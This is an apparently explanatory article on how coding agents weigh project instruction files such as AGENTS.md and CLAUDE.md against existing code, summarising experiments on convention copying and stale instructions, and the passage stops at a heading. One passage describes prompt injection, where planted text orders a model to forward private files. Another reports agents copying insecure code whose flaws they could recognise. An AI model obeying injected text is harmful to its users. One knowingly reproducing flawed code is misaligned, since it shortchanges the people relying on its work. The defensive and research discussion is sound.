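# Project instruction files and codebase conventions as sources of implicit intent for coding agents

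## What instruction files and existing code tell a coding agent

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to change software. It reads and edits files in a repository (the folder, usually under version control, that holds a project's code), runs commands such as the test suite, and repeats these steps until the model issues no more actions. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two widely used examples. People direct these agents in ordinary language, often in a sentence or two, and the agent has to decide the rest. It relies mainly on the existing code and the project instruction file, a text file that developers write for agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

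Suppose the maintainer of a web application types "add an export of users to CSV". The maintainer has specified a feature and a file format, but not the new function's name, the folder it goes in, whether the application should log each export, or what should happen if the database query fails halfway through (raise an exception, return an error object, or write a partial file). The maintainer also hasn't mentioned tests, or whether they belong beside the code or in a separate folder. The request doesn't list the columns to include either, and a table of users may well hold email addresses and password hashes. Most maintainers have views on all of this that they didn't think to type, and would object in review to a wrong guess.

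The direct request is what the maintainer typed. Implicit intent is what the maintainer wants but didn't state, and the specification gap is the difference between the request and everything the maintainer wants. An agent can close some of this gap by reading the repository. If every export in the application logs through the same helper function, that is a convention: a choice the project makes consistently where several choices would work. A single existing export of orders is a precedent, which is code that shows how an earlier change made such a choice. A project can have precedents without a convention, as when three exports handle errors in three different ways. When neither precedents nor instructions indicate which option to choose, the agent falls back on a default, which is whatever the model tends to write without such guidance.

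A project instruction file closes part of the gap in writing. Here is an invented one for the application in the example:

```
# AGENTS.md

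## Commands
- Test one file while working: `pytest tests/<area>/<file>.py`
- Before finishing: `pytest` and `ruff check .`

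## Conventions
- New exports follow `app/exports/orders.py`, error handling included.
- Export tests live in `tests/exports/`.
- `app/client/` is generated. Edit `schema.yaml`, then run `make client`.
```

The format has no required fields. According to its website, AGENTS.md, it is standard Markdown (plain text with light formatting marks) under any headings the writer likes. A longer sample on the site includes an instruction to add or update tests "even if nobody asked", which directly states an intent that would otherwise be implicit. The invented file above specifies where the tests go and points to a precedent for error handling, but it doesn't cover the columns.

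*Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) proposes deciding what to include by asking whether knowing each instruction would change what the agent does. An agent can usually work out a project's language, common naming patterns and test locations unaided, but it can't reliably tell when the obvious command is wrong. Kubo, a Go project, has agents run `make build` instead of the usual `go build` because its build script supplies flags that the program needs. Gutenberg, the WordPress editor, documents that its lower-level packages must not depend on higher-level ones, a constraint an agent might otherwise discover only after writing a plausible change that violates it. Kearns also prefers naming one canonical file for new code to imitate over writing "follow existing patterns", which leaves the agent to decide which patterns count.

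### How each source reaches the model

The model itself has no access to a disk. It receives a sequence of text and produces more text. Around it sits the harness, the software that assembles that sequence, runs the tools the model asks for and returns their output. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described what the harness in Codex puts in front of the model before any work begins. Most items carry a role, and the roles run in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. A Codex session opens like this:

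1. A system message, which OpenAI's server controls, then the definitions of the available tools and the base instructions for the particular model.
2. A developer message about permissions, such as which folders Codex may write to and when it should ask before running a command.
3. Optionally, a second developer message from the user's own configuration file.
4. A user message with the combined text of the instruction files, if there are any.
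5. A user message giving the working folder and the command shell.
6. The direct request, also a user message.

The instruction file and the request therefore arrive in the same role, with the file first. The list does not include the project's source code.

OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes how Codex assembles the fourth item. Codex starts with the user-level file in `~/.codex`, which applies to all of the user's projects. It then finds the project root, typically the top folder of the Git repository, and walks down to the folder where the user started the session. From each folder it takes the first file it finds, looking for `AGENTS.override.md`, then `AGENTS.md`, then any other names the user has configured. It joins the files with the broadest first and stops adding them once the total reaches 32 KiB, a limit the user can raise. If someone starts Codex in `services/payments`,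 it loads the user-level file, the root file and the payments file, but not a file in `services/search`.

Claude Code works along similar lines. Anthropic lists four kinds of CLAUDE.md file in its documentation, in the order in which the harness loads them:

| Order | Location | Who it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A system folder, such as `/etc/claude-code/CLAUDE.md` on Linux | Everyone in an organization |
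| 2 | `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` | One user, in all projects |
| 3 | `./CLAUDE.md` or `./.claude/CLAUDE.md` | The whole team, through version control |
| 4 | `./CLAUDE.local.md` | One user, in this project |

For the last two kinds, Claude Code checks the working folder and every folder above it, and puts the files nearest the working folder last. All of these files are auto-loaded, meaning the harness places them in the model's context at the start of the session. Files in folders below the working folder load later, when Claude first reads or edits another file in the same folder. Anthropic states that the text of a CLAUDE.md arrives as a user message after the system prompt, which matches Codex. Unlike Codex, Claude Code loads the whole of any startup file up to 4 MiB, though Anthropic recommends staying under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence to the instructions.

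Claude Code also reads AGENTS.md, but by default only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or private `CLAUDE.local.md` in the working folder or above it. If a developer adds a `CLAUDE.local.md` for personal notes to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, Claude Code stops reading the team's AGENTS.md in that developer's sessions, and the developer may not notice.

Both harnesses mostly join instruction files together and leave the model to resolve any contradictions. OpenAI says files closer to the working folder override earlier ones because they appear later in the prompt, but the earlier text remains in the prompt too. The exception is `AGENTS.override.md`, which replaces the ordinary file in its folder. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions, and it calls these files context, "not enforced configuration". For a rule that must always hold, Anthropic recommends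 a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model does.

Nearly all source code, by contrast, reaches the model as the output of a tool the model chose to call. In Bolin's worked example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in the README file. The model requests the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. There are small exceptions, such as the Codex extension for code editors, which automatically includes the list of open files and any text the user has selected, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*.

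In the CSV example, the agent might search the repository for "csv", find `app/exports/orders.py` and open it. It then has a precedent to copy. If the orders export uses a differently named helper and the search misses it, the agent won't see that precedent. Even if the agent reads the file, it can't tell from the code whether the maintainers want the pattern repeated or have meant to replace it for two years. An instruction file gives the agent directions without a search, while existing code gives it only an example, which it has to find and from which it must guess the rule.

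Bolin's ordering of roles is an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources by authority that models are trained to apply when their inputs conflict. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed such training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* in 2024. A main aim was to prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or document (say, an order to forward the user's private files) and a model that gives all text equal authority obeys it. Their ranking puts the system message first, the user's messages next and text returned by tools last, so the model should treat a command in tool output as information and carry on with its task. A coding agent reads the project's code through tools but receives the instruction file as a user message, so the file ranks higher. This may explain why agents follow a file after the code has changed, but the ranking concerns conflicting instructions,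 and ordinary code isn't an instruction, so it's unclear how far the ranking applies. Roles alone also can't place the user's direct request above the file, as the AGENTS.md site says it should be, because both arrive as user messages.

### Where AGENTS.md came from

At first, each tool had its own filename for instructions. Amp's *From AGENT.md to AGENTS.md* recounts that Amp, a coding agent, began supporting a file called AGENT.md in May 2025, and that OpenAI soon afterwards chose AGENTS.md for its own agent. Amp offered to switch to OpenAI's filename if OpenAI could get the agents.md domain, and switched after OpenAI got it.

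OpenAI (2025) says that AGENTS.md was released in August 2025 and began as an internal way to give Codex a predictable place to find a project's coding conventions, build steps and testing requirements. Within weeks, GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) that its agent would read AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md alongside its own `copilot-instructions.md`. In December 2025 OpenAI gave the format to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body it had co-founded with Anthropic and Block. By OpenAI's count, more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks had adopted the format.

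Anthropic helped found the body that looks after AGENTS.md, yet Claude Code didn't read the file directly until version 2.1.277, in September 2026. In *I don't want AGENTS.md*, Sarajčić (2026) opposes the change and objects to using one file for every agent in a repository. Sarajčić argues that agents that plan, build and review a change have different jobs, and that a reviewer that reads the builder's instructions takes on the builder's framing. Sarajčić was writing for Kogen, a tool that gives each role separate instructions, so the argument also promotes the product. Still, AGENTS.md has no standard way to address some agents and not others.

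*GHAgentFiles* (Cardoen, Mens and Decan) gives the best recent figures on how common instruction files are. Its July 2026 search covered 165,281 established GitHub repositories, each at least a year old, with 300 or more commits and some activity in the past year. About 15% of them (24,836) contained at least one instruction file for agents. Claude's files made up 36.7% of the instruction files and AGENTS.md 35.1%, with Copilot's and Cursor's well behind. Growth picked up after June 2025 and again in December, then eased slightly after April 2026. The 15% is hard to compare with OpenAI's figure of 60,000, because the AGENTS.md site bases that figure on a GitHub search with no minimum age or activity. Counting files also overstates the number of projects; for example, OpenAI's main repository alone had 88 AGENTS.md files at the time of the site's count. Most established projects had no instruction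 file by mid-2026, so an agent working in one of them had only the code and the request to work from.

### What developers write in the files

In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories. Each repository had at least five GitHub stars and came from a dataset of projects to which coding agents had contributed. The files were fairly short, with a median of 485 words for CLAUDE.md and about 335 for AGENTS.md. Two people labeled a random sample of 332 files by hand, using 16 categories of content, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on about 80% of the labels, so differences of a few percentage points between categories mean little.

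The table gives eight of the categories. The last column applies each one to the CSV request, as an illustration.

| Category | Share of files | What it could settle for the CSV export |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% | Where tests go and how to run them |
| Implementation details | 70.8% | Naming, code style |
| Architecture | 68.1% | Which package the export belongs in |
| Development process | 65.1% | How to write up the commit |
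| Build and run | 63.0% | How to start the application and try it |
| Debugging | 25.3% | What to do when the query fails |
| Security | 14.8% | Who may export, and which columns |
| Performance | 14.5% | Whether to load every user into memory at once |

A file counts toward a category if it has any instruction of that type, so these shares overstate how thoroughly the files cover each topic. "Testing" may mean a page on how to write a good test or a single command. Still, the files cover well what an agent needs to produce a working change in roughly the house style. They give much less guidance on whether the change is safe to ship, and Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that developers provide few guardrails for security or speed. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because a project can also enforce security through automated checks, access permissions and human review,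 and Kearns advises moving rules out of prose wherever a tool can enforce them. But no formatter or standard check would enforce this particular team's preference to keep email addresses out of its exports. The typical instruction file also gives no guidance on this part of the CSV request, where a wrong guess could do the most damage.

Developers keep revising these files. Depending on the tool, between 59% and 67% of the files had changed in more than one commit, typically with one to three days between changes. In 100 later commits that the researchers read by hand, 66 added instructions, while the researchers found only 19 deletions. Files that grow this way are likely to collect instructions that are no longer true of the project.

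The same study offers limited evidence that a written convention can affect the code agents write. The researchers found two projects that had added a rule requiring four-space indentation partway through their history, and counted violations in agent-written lines before and after. The violation rate fell from 61% to 11% of lines in the project that used Claude Code, and from 20% to 8% in the one that used GitHub Copilot. Indentation is one of the easiest rules to follow and check, and the researchers acknowledge that two cases can't establish cause. Other things may have changed over the same months, including the model behind the agent and the amount of correctly indented code it had to copy from.

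## How existing code steers an agent: an experiment with 5,625 trials

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of written rules, like the one on indentation, from that of existing code. They ran 5,625 sessions with four coding agents. In each session, an agent added a small feature that it could write correctly in either of two ways, and the researchers varied what the existing code and the instructions indicated about which to use. The agents usually copied the code closest to their task, even when they would have chosen differently in an empty project. A written rule nearly always changed their choice when it was explicitly given priority over the existing code.

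### Learning conventions from code

Programs could pick up a project's habits from its code well before coding agents existed. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, trained n-gram models, which predict each token (a name, symbol or keyword) from the few tokens before it. They used ten Java projects and, for comparison, a collection of English texts. They scored the models by cross-entropy, the average surprise per token in text that the model hasn't seen:

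$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(a_i \mid a_1 \ldots a_{i-1})$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At 8 bits, predicting the next token is as hard as guessing among 256 equally likely options. English scored a little under 8 bits with the longer n-grams, while Java fell below 2 bits in some cases. Java's strict grammar might have explained the difference, so the researchers also tested each project's model on the other nine projects. Cross-entropy was always lower within a project than between projects. Each project therefore has regularities that the language doesn't impose, such as its own vocabulary and patterns of function calls.

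In *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014), Allamanis, Barr and colleagues used such regularities to build a tool called Naturalize. They divided conventions into "laws", which a team writes down and enforces, and "mores", which are unwritten common practices. About a third of the code reviews they examined contained feedback on conventions. In one Microsoft review, a colleague objected to parameters called `res` and `str`, and the author renamed them `queryResults` and `queryStrings`. Naturalize learns how a codebase names and formats things, flags choices that are surprising for that codebase and suggests more likely ones. Its top naming suggestion was right 94% of the time, and open-source projects accepted 14 of the 18 patches the researchers based on its suggestions. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017), this approach is appealing because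 a team can find out which conventions its code follows without first defining any rules.

Naturalize makes no suggestion where a codebase shows no consensus. But a coding agent writing a new function has to choose a name and an error path even when the existing functions are inconsistent.

### Six choices with two right answers

Zhu and colleagues used Flask, a Python framework, to build a small web application for managing tasks. It has six endpoints, the functions that answer requests from other programs. Three create, update and list tasks, and three do the same for projects, each in its own file. The agent had to add a seventh endpoint, which returns a single task.

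The application stores each task's identifier as an integer. The new endpoint can return it as a number, `"id": 1`, or as text, `"id": "1"`. Hidden tests checked that the right task came back and accepted either form, and a separate program then inspected the agent's code to record which form it had used. The feature itself stayed the same throughout, so a shift in the agent's choice had to come from something else. The researchers set up five other choices in the same way:

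| Choice | Baseline | Alternative | Agents' default |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID format | `"id": 1` | `"id": "1"` | Baseline |
| Field names | `project_id` | `projectId` | Baseline |
| Response shape | Flat object | Object wrapped under a `data` key | Baseline |
| Boolean names | `completed` | `is_completed` | Baseline |
| Missing record | Return the 404 error directly | Raise an error for a central handler | Baseline |
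| Priority labels | `if`/`elif` chain | Dictionary lookup | Alternative |

Zhu and colleagues assigned the labels "baseline" and "alternative" before running any agent, and neither label means that an option is better. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI. They ran each combination of agent, choice and test condition 15 times, using a fresh copy of the repository each time.

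To find the defaults, the researchers deleted all six endpoints and kept only the database code and the application's skeleton. In 359 of 360 runs, the agents made the choice in the last column. The exception was a Sonnet run that wrote an `if`/`elif` chain. Models from two companies, in two harnesses, had the same six defaults. The researchers point out that each default is the most direct way to write the feature in Python and Flask, while the other option usually adds something the task doesn't require, such as a conversion or a wrapper.

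*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that older models also had broadly similar coding styles. It compared functions by GPT-4 and four smaller models with the versions that human developers had written for the same projects, and found 24 kinds of stylistic difference between the models' code and the humans', from spacing and naming to error handling. Of 1,557 distinct solutions that passed the tests, the researchers judged that only 73 matched the human version in style. These models wrote one function at a time and couldn't explore a repository as an agent does, so they had far less opportunity to pick up its style.

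When Zhu and colleagues restored the six endpoints in the Flask experiment and wrote all of them contrary to the agents' default, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. They had used a dictionary lookup for priority labels in 59 of 60 runs when there was nothing to copy, but in none of 60 once all six endpoints had `if`/`elif` chains. A developer who tries an agent on an empty project therefore learns little about the style it will use in one with existing code.

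### Which examples an agent copies

Code in a real project is often inconsistent, for instance when a team is halfway through changing a convention. To imitate this, the researchers switched one, two or three of the task files to the alternative and left the project files at the baseline. Then they did the reverse. The table shows how many of the 60 runs for each choice (15 per agent) used the alternative. One cell has 59 runs because the researchers couldn't classify one result.

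| Choice | 0 task files | 1 task file | 2 task files | 3 task files | 3 project files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID format | 0 | 13 of 59 | 49 | 60 | 0 |
| Field names | 0 | 7 | 36 | 60 | 0 |
| Response shape | 0 | 0 | 4 | 47 | 0 |
| Boolean names | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| Missing record | 0 | 27 | 42 | 60 | 6 |
| Priority labels | 0 | 27 | 43 | 60 | 7 |
| All choices | 0% | 21% | 49% | 96% | 4% |

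Few of the choices follow the steady climb in the bottom row. For Boolean names, the agents kept the old form in 59 of 60 runs when two of the three task files used the new one, and switched completely when all three did. For missing records, a single file changed the choice in almost half the runs. A team converting its code file by file can't assume that agents will start using the new form once most of the files have it.

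The last two columns compare three examples in the task files (347 of 360 runs) with three in the project files (13 of 360). Priority labels were the hardest test because the project files and the agents' own default both used the dictionary lookup. The agents still copied the `if`/`elif` chains from the task files in 53 of 60 runs.

The researchers found that Sonnet had seen the project files' ID format even when it didn't follow it. In all 45 runs in which some project files used text IDs, those files had appeared in its context, and 22 transcripts explicitly discussed the conflict, but Sonnet returned a number every time. Project files did have some influence when they agreed with the task files. When only the task files wrapped their responses, Sonnet wrapped its own in 8 of 15 runs and Opus in 9. When the project files did too, both agents wrapped every response.

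Which of the task files held the example also mattered. The researchers kept the number of examples fixed and moved them between the create, update and list endpoints, with these results out of 15 runs:

| Setting | Create | Update | List | Create + update | Create + list | Update + list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID format, Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11–15 | 11–15 | 11–15 |
| ID format, GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 15 |
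| ID format, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| Field names, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 9 |

The placement of examples affected how often some agents copied them. GPT-6 Sol copied two text-ID examples in 0 of 15 trials when they were in the create and update files, and in all 15 when they were in the update and list files. For field names, Sonnet copied a single example in the list file more often than two examples in the other files. Opus showed no detectable effect of placement.

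Zhu and colleagues don't explain what is special about the list file. A plausible reason is that listing tasks is the existing operation most like retrieving one, since creating and updating both change the data. If so, the agents look for the nearest equivalent of what they have to write and give it more weight than its share of the examples. In the runs that produced the 21% in the previous table, the lone example was in the list file, so a lone example somewhere less prominent would probably have had less effect.

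The task files dealt with the same kind of record as the new endpoint and were also closer to it in the repository than the project files were, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. In the CSV example, an export of users does the same kind of thing as the export of orders, but it deals with the same records as the rest of the user code. If the order export and the user code handle errors differently, the experiment doesn't indicate which one an agent would copy.

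### Written rules and code examples

A maintainer may want a new endpoint to differ from the existing ones. To test how to request this, Zhu and colleagues wrote all six existing endpoints one way and asked Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol for the other. They tested two conventions, ID format and response shape. Some direct requests contained a written rule, such as "Serialize task identifiers as strings in the new endpoint", followed by a sentence saying it overrode the existing handlers. Others contained only a code snippet showing the target form, such as `"id": str(task.id)`. The rest had both or neither. A run counted as a success if the code passed the hidden tests and used the target form.

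| Setting | Neither | Example only | Rule only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID format, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| ID format, GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Response shape, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Response shape, GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total of 60 | 0 | 38 | 59 | 60 |

The rule succeeded in 59 of 60 runs. The example succeeded in 38 of 60, including all 30 with GPT-6 Sol but only 8 of 30 with Sonnet. Sonnet never followed the text-ID snippet, though it had copied the same form from a single file in the repository in 10 of 15 runs. Zhu and colleagues interpret the snippet as one more precedent competing with those in the repository, whereas a stated priority resolves the conflict.

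That interpretation fits the results, but the rule and the snippet differed in two ways. The rule was in words rather than code, and only the rule came with a statement that it took precedence. No run included a rule without that statement or a snippet with it, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the result. This matters for instruction files because a typical line gives an instruction without saying whether it takes precedence. For example, the invented AGENTS.md for the CSV application has "New exports follow `app/exports/orders.py`", but it doesn't cover what to do if other exports differ.

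The instruction hierarchy ranks the direct request above tool output, such as the existing endpoints. Sonnet still mostly followed the endpoints rather than the snippet, as one would expect if the hierarchy applies only to instructions.

In further runs, the researchers moved the written rule from the direct request to the project instruction file (CLAUDE.md for Sonnet, AGENTS.md for GPT-6 Sol). The agents followed it in all 60 runs, the same as when it was in the request, though the data are still compatible with a true difference of about six percentage points either way. The conditions were also easy, since the runs tested only one rule on one small feature. An instruction file can override existing code just as effectively when the file, not the code, is out of date, which *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examines.

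### Four open-source repositories

The Flask application is tiny and artificial, so the researchers repeated parts of the experiment in four open-source web services, two in Python, one in Go and one in TypeScript. They rewrote the existing endpoints to follow one pattern or the other, then had agents add a new endpoint.

An endpoint could handle an error by passing it to a central handler or by building the error response itself. All four agents were tested on this choice, in 960 runs. In 945 runs, the code passed the tests and used a pattern that the researchers could classify, and all 945 matched the endpoints for the same resource. Changing the pattern in another resource's endpoints had no effect.

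For response shape, 355 of 417 working endpoints (85%) matched the local code. That percentage overstates the influence of existing code, because agents in the Flask application already returned flat objects by default. When the local endpoints returned flat objects, all 207 new ones did too. When the local endpoints wrapped their responses, 148 of 210 new ones did (70%), which better measures how far existing code can move an agent from its default. GPT-6 Sol wrapped 94 of 105 responses and Sonnet 54 of 105. In the Go repository, where every local endpoint wrapped its responses, GPT-6 Sol always did the same, but Sonnet never did in 30 runs.

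A written rule was more dependable. When local endpoints returned flat responses and there was no rule, none of 120 runs produced a wrapped response. With a rule in the project instruction file, 117 of 120 produced one that passed the tests. All three failures came from Sonnet in a single repository. It kept the flat form in two of them, and in the third it wrapped the response but failed a test.

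### Whether agents can tell a constraint from an accident

In the Flask runs with existing endpoints, the request asked the agent to follow the conventions of the existing code, as many contribution guidelines do, so the agents were to some extent obeying an instruction when they copied. The instruction may well have made them copy more overall, but it was the same in every condition, so it can't explain why they preferred task files to project files or one task file to another. Zhu and colleagues write that agents in the open-source repositories had no guidance about the choice, but this doesn't establish whether those agents received the general instruction to follow conventions.

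In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents copy insecure code, with and without such an instruction. In 20 pairs of tasks from five widely used C and C++ projects, they removed a piece of code where a memory-safety flaw had once occurred and asked an agent to write it again. The tasks in each pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project had safeguards, such as a check that the program doesn't read past the end of a buffer. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. Telling agents to follow the existing style strengthened the effect, while a warning to be careful about security weakened it but didn't remove it. Agents therefore copy existing code without being asked to, but the sentence in the Flask experiment probably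 did inflate its figures.

Sun and colleagues also placed insecure applications beside a new, independent one in the same repository. The insecure applications reduced the share of correct and secure results by only 3.4 points on average, compared with a repository that had no neighboring applications. The comparison between the two tests is rough because their programming languages and flaws differ, but like the Flask results, it suggests that code that does nearly the same job influences an agent much more than code that is merely nearby.

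Code also records a choice without the reason for it. Endpoints that return IDs as numbers look the same whether a mobile app breaks on text or the first developer never thought about it. In the Flask experiment the reason made no difference, since both options worked. The choice did matter in the C and C++ tasks, where agents wrote vulnerable code. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review that code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. When asked instead why they had written it that way, they attributed the choice to similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. In many of these cases, then, the agent copied a mistake it could recognize. An agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but here it agrees with the experimental comparison.

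OpenAI saw an early form of this in Codex, its 2021 code-completion model, which shares its name with the company's later agent. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that the model wrote more bugs after a prompt containing subtle bugs, even when instructed to write correct code. The paper calls this misalignment because the model could do better and didn't. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) adds that the gap between buggy and clean prompts grew with model size. It suggests that this happens because buggy code in the training data tends to come before more buggy code, so a model that predicts text well will continue the pattern. Today's agents have had much more training in completing tasks, so it isn't clear how much of their copying has the same cause.

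Inferring a project's requirements from its code takes more than finding the nearest example. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RepoNorm, a system that infers them in advance, and illustrates its method with Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates. Jinja has filters that take a list and return one value.

1. RepoNorm notices that two of these filters, `first` and `random`, return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. It proposes that all filters of this type do so.
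2. It checks the other filters in the file. `last`, `min` and `max` fit the proposal. `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string.
3. It narrows the rule to filters that pick an element out of the list, which excludes `sum` and `join`, and checks again.
4. It counts `min` and `max` as a single piece of evidence, because they share a helper function.
5. It can search the project's history for a change that confirms or contradicts the rule. Here it finds a reorganization of the code in which the developers kept the behavior.

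An agent writing a new filter could get this wrong if it copied the first existing filter it opened, and the result would depend on whether that filter was `first` or `sum`. RepoNorm's rules were correct in 86% of a sample, but the method shows only how widely a pattern is used and whether developers have kept it, not why they chose it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that projects record the reasons themselves.

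Past changes can also teach an agent what a project's maintainers prefer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Commit*, argue that a snapshot of a repository doesn't show why its developers made particular choices. They had an agent attempt 24 past changes without seeing the developers' solutions, then compare each attempt with the actual solution and write notes on the differences. They then gave it seven later tasks. In the best of four set-ups, the overlap between the files it changed and those the developers had changed rose from 61% to 80%, while in another it stayed at 71%. Seven tasks from one private repository are too few to establish how well this works.

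### Conventions that agents miss

Maintainers often find that agents' changes don't fit in well, which suggests that agents don't copy local code as faithfully everywhere as they did in the Flask application. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three established Python projects review 296 agent-written changes without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had merged.

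Their reasons included code that didn't work, code that broke something else, and poor code quality, which covered both bad style and departures from the project's standards. The code quality category is too broad to show how many rejections were about conventions. The agents were also from 2024 and 2025, and had no chance to revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with project standards.

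He and colleagues measured conventions more directly. They compiled 160 norms, their term for both written requirements and unwritten conventions, from six Python projects and checked which ones agents met on 121 tasks. The agents ran on three lightweight models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Without RepoNorm's guidance, they met between 43% and 52% of the norms that the task description hadn't spelled out, and with it they met between 50% and 61%.

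This is far below the near-perfect imitation in the Flask application. The models were weaker, but the type of norm seems to matter more. Without guidance, the same agents scored 88% to 96% on norms about how the program behaves, such as its public interface and compatibility, but only 25% to 34% on norms about the rest of a contribution, such as tests, documentation and the changelog. In one Jinja task, an agent added an option to a filter, wrote tests for it and updated its documentation. The code passed all 171 checks, but the agent didn't add an entry to `CHANGES.rst`, which Jinja's guide for contributors requires. An agent can learn from the neighboring filters how to handle errors, but not that each change needs a changelog entry. Zhu and colleagues tested only choices that are visible in the neighboring code, where copying is most likely to work.

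Agents can also imitate existing code when they should call it. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 chains of five related tasks, with one repository per chain and a new session for every task. The agents read 83.6% of the relevant functions already in the repository at the first task, but only 35.4% at the fifth. They read nearly all of the functions they had written in earlier tasks, yet the share of those they called fell from 83.9% to 69.1%. By the fifth task, half of the chains contained a second version of existing logic, while the test pass rate hardly changed. In the CSV application, an agent might similarly read the shared logging helper and then write a similar one inside the new export.

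Reviewers don't reliably catch this. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents' proposed changes contained more redundant code than human developers' changes, yet reviewers' comments on them were less negative. The paper suggests that plausible-looking code hides the duplication. *SWE-CI* (2026) compared successful solutions by models with those by humans. The models did well on Pylint, a checker for general Python style such as line length and naming, but worse on a measure of how easy the code is to maintain. Pylint's standard rules are the Python community's, so a good score doesn't show that code follows a particular project's habits.

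Neither the copying nor the shared defaults have so far made code in long-lived projects measurably more uniform. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre et al., 2026) compared versions of 50 Java and Python projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026, the last after coding agents had begun contributing to them. Functions within the Java projects had become less alike, and those within the Python projects showed no significant change. If agents mainly reproduced the code around them, one might expect functions to become more alike. However, the measure is coarse for this purpose, because two functions can return their IDs in the same format and still differ in most other respects. The 2026 versions also contain code that no agent wrote.

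## When the instruction file and the code disagree: forty projects with outdated files

A line in a project instruction file can become wrong without anyone editing it. Suppose a team's CLAUDE.md contains "Use print() for progress messages", which was the team's practice when someone wrote it. The team later switches to Python's standard logging module but doesn't delete the line. The line is now a stale instruction, and agents receive a written rule for one convention along with a codebase full of the other. Agents in the Flask experiment nearly always followed a written rule over contrary code, but that rule expressed what the maintainers wanted. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu tested rules that no longer matched the code, and agents still followed them in about nine out of ten choices.

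### Money as floating-point numbers

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had already reported the same tendency in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*. They gave agents a workspace with a STYLE.md file listing ten engineering rules and existing modules that contradicted either four or all ten of them. A script assigned tasks one at a time, and each task required a new function in which the agent had to decide all ten points again.

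One of the rules covered how to store prices. Floating-point numbers represent most decimal fractions, such as 0.10, only approximately, so totals can be off by a cent. Programmers usually avoid this by storing prices in whole cents. In the first version of the experiment, the document required whole cents and the existing code used floating-point numbers. The agents used whole cents, but they might have done so simply because it is good practice.

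The researchers therefore reversed the two sources, putting the worse practice in the document and the better one in the code. The agents still followed the document. They wrote money as floating-point numbers and recorded times without a time zone, though the existing code did neither. Across both versions, they followed the document on every contested point in all 39 trials, which covered several models and two harnesses. With 39 trials, the true rate could be as low as 91%. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the result is too uniform for that to matter much.

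A second experiment measured what a wrong document costs compared with having none. The researchers scored each decision by whether the agent wrote it the better way:

| What the agent had | Decisions | Written the better way |
|---|---|---|
| A document that agreed with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| The code alone | 1,065 | 33% |
| A stale document that contradicted the code | 1,195 | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than leaving it. That holds when the team knows the file is wrong, but by the same figures it is usually better to keep a line that only might be wrong. If the line has a probability $p$ of being stale, agents would choose the better form in a share $1-p$ of decisions with the line and 0.33 without it, so deleting it helps only when $p$ is above about two thirds. This calculation treats every bad decision as equally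 harmful, which a team handling money wouldn't do.

The 33% is also surprisingly low, given how faithfully agents copied existing endpoints in the Flask application. The Flask requests asked agents to follow existing conventions, which may explain some of the difference. If agents copied the code more reliably here too, a stale document would do more harm and a correct one would help less.

### Forty projects and 320 runs

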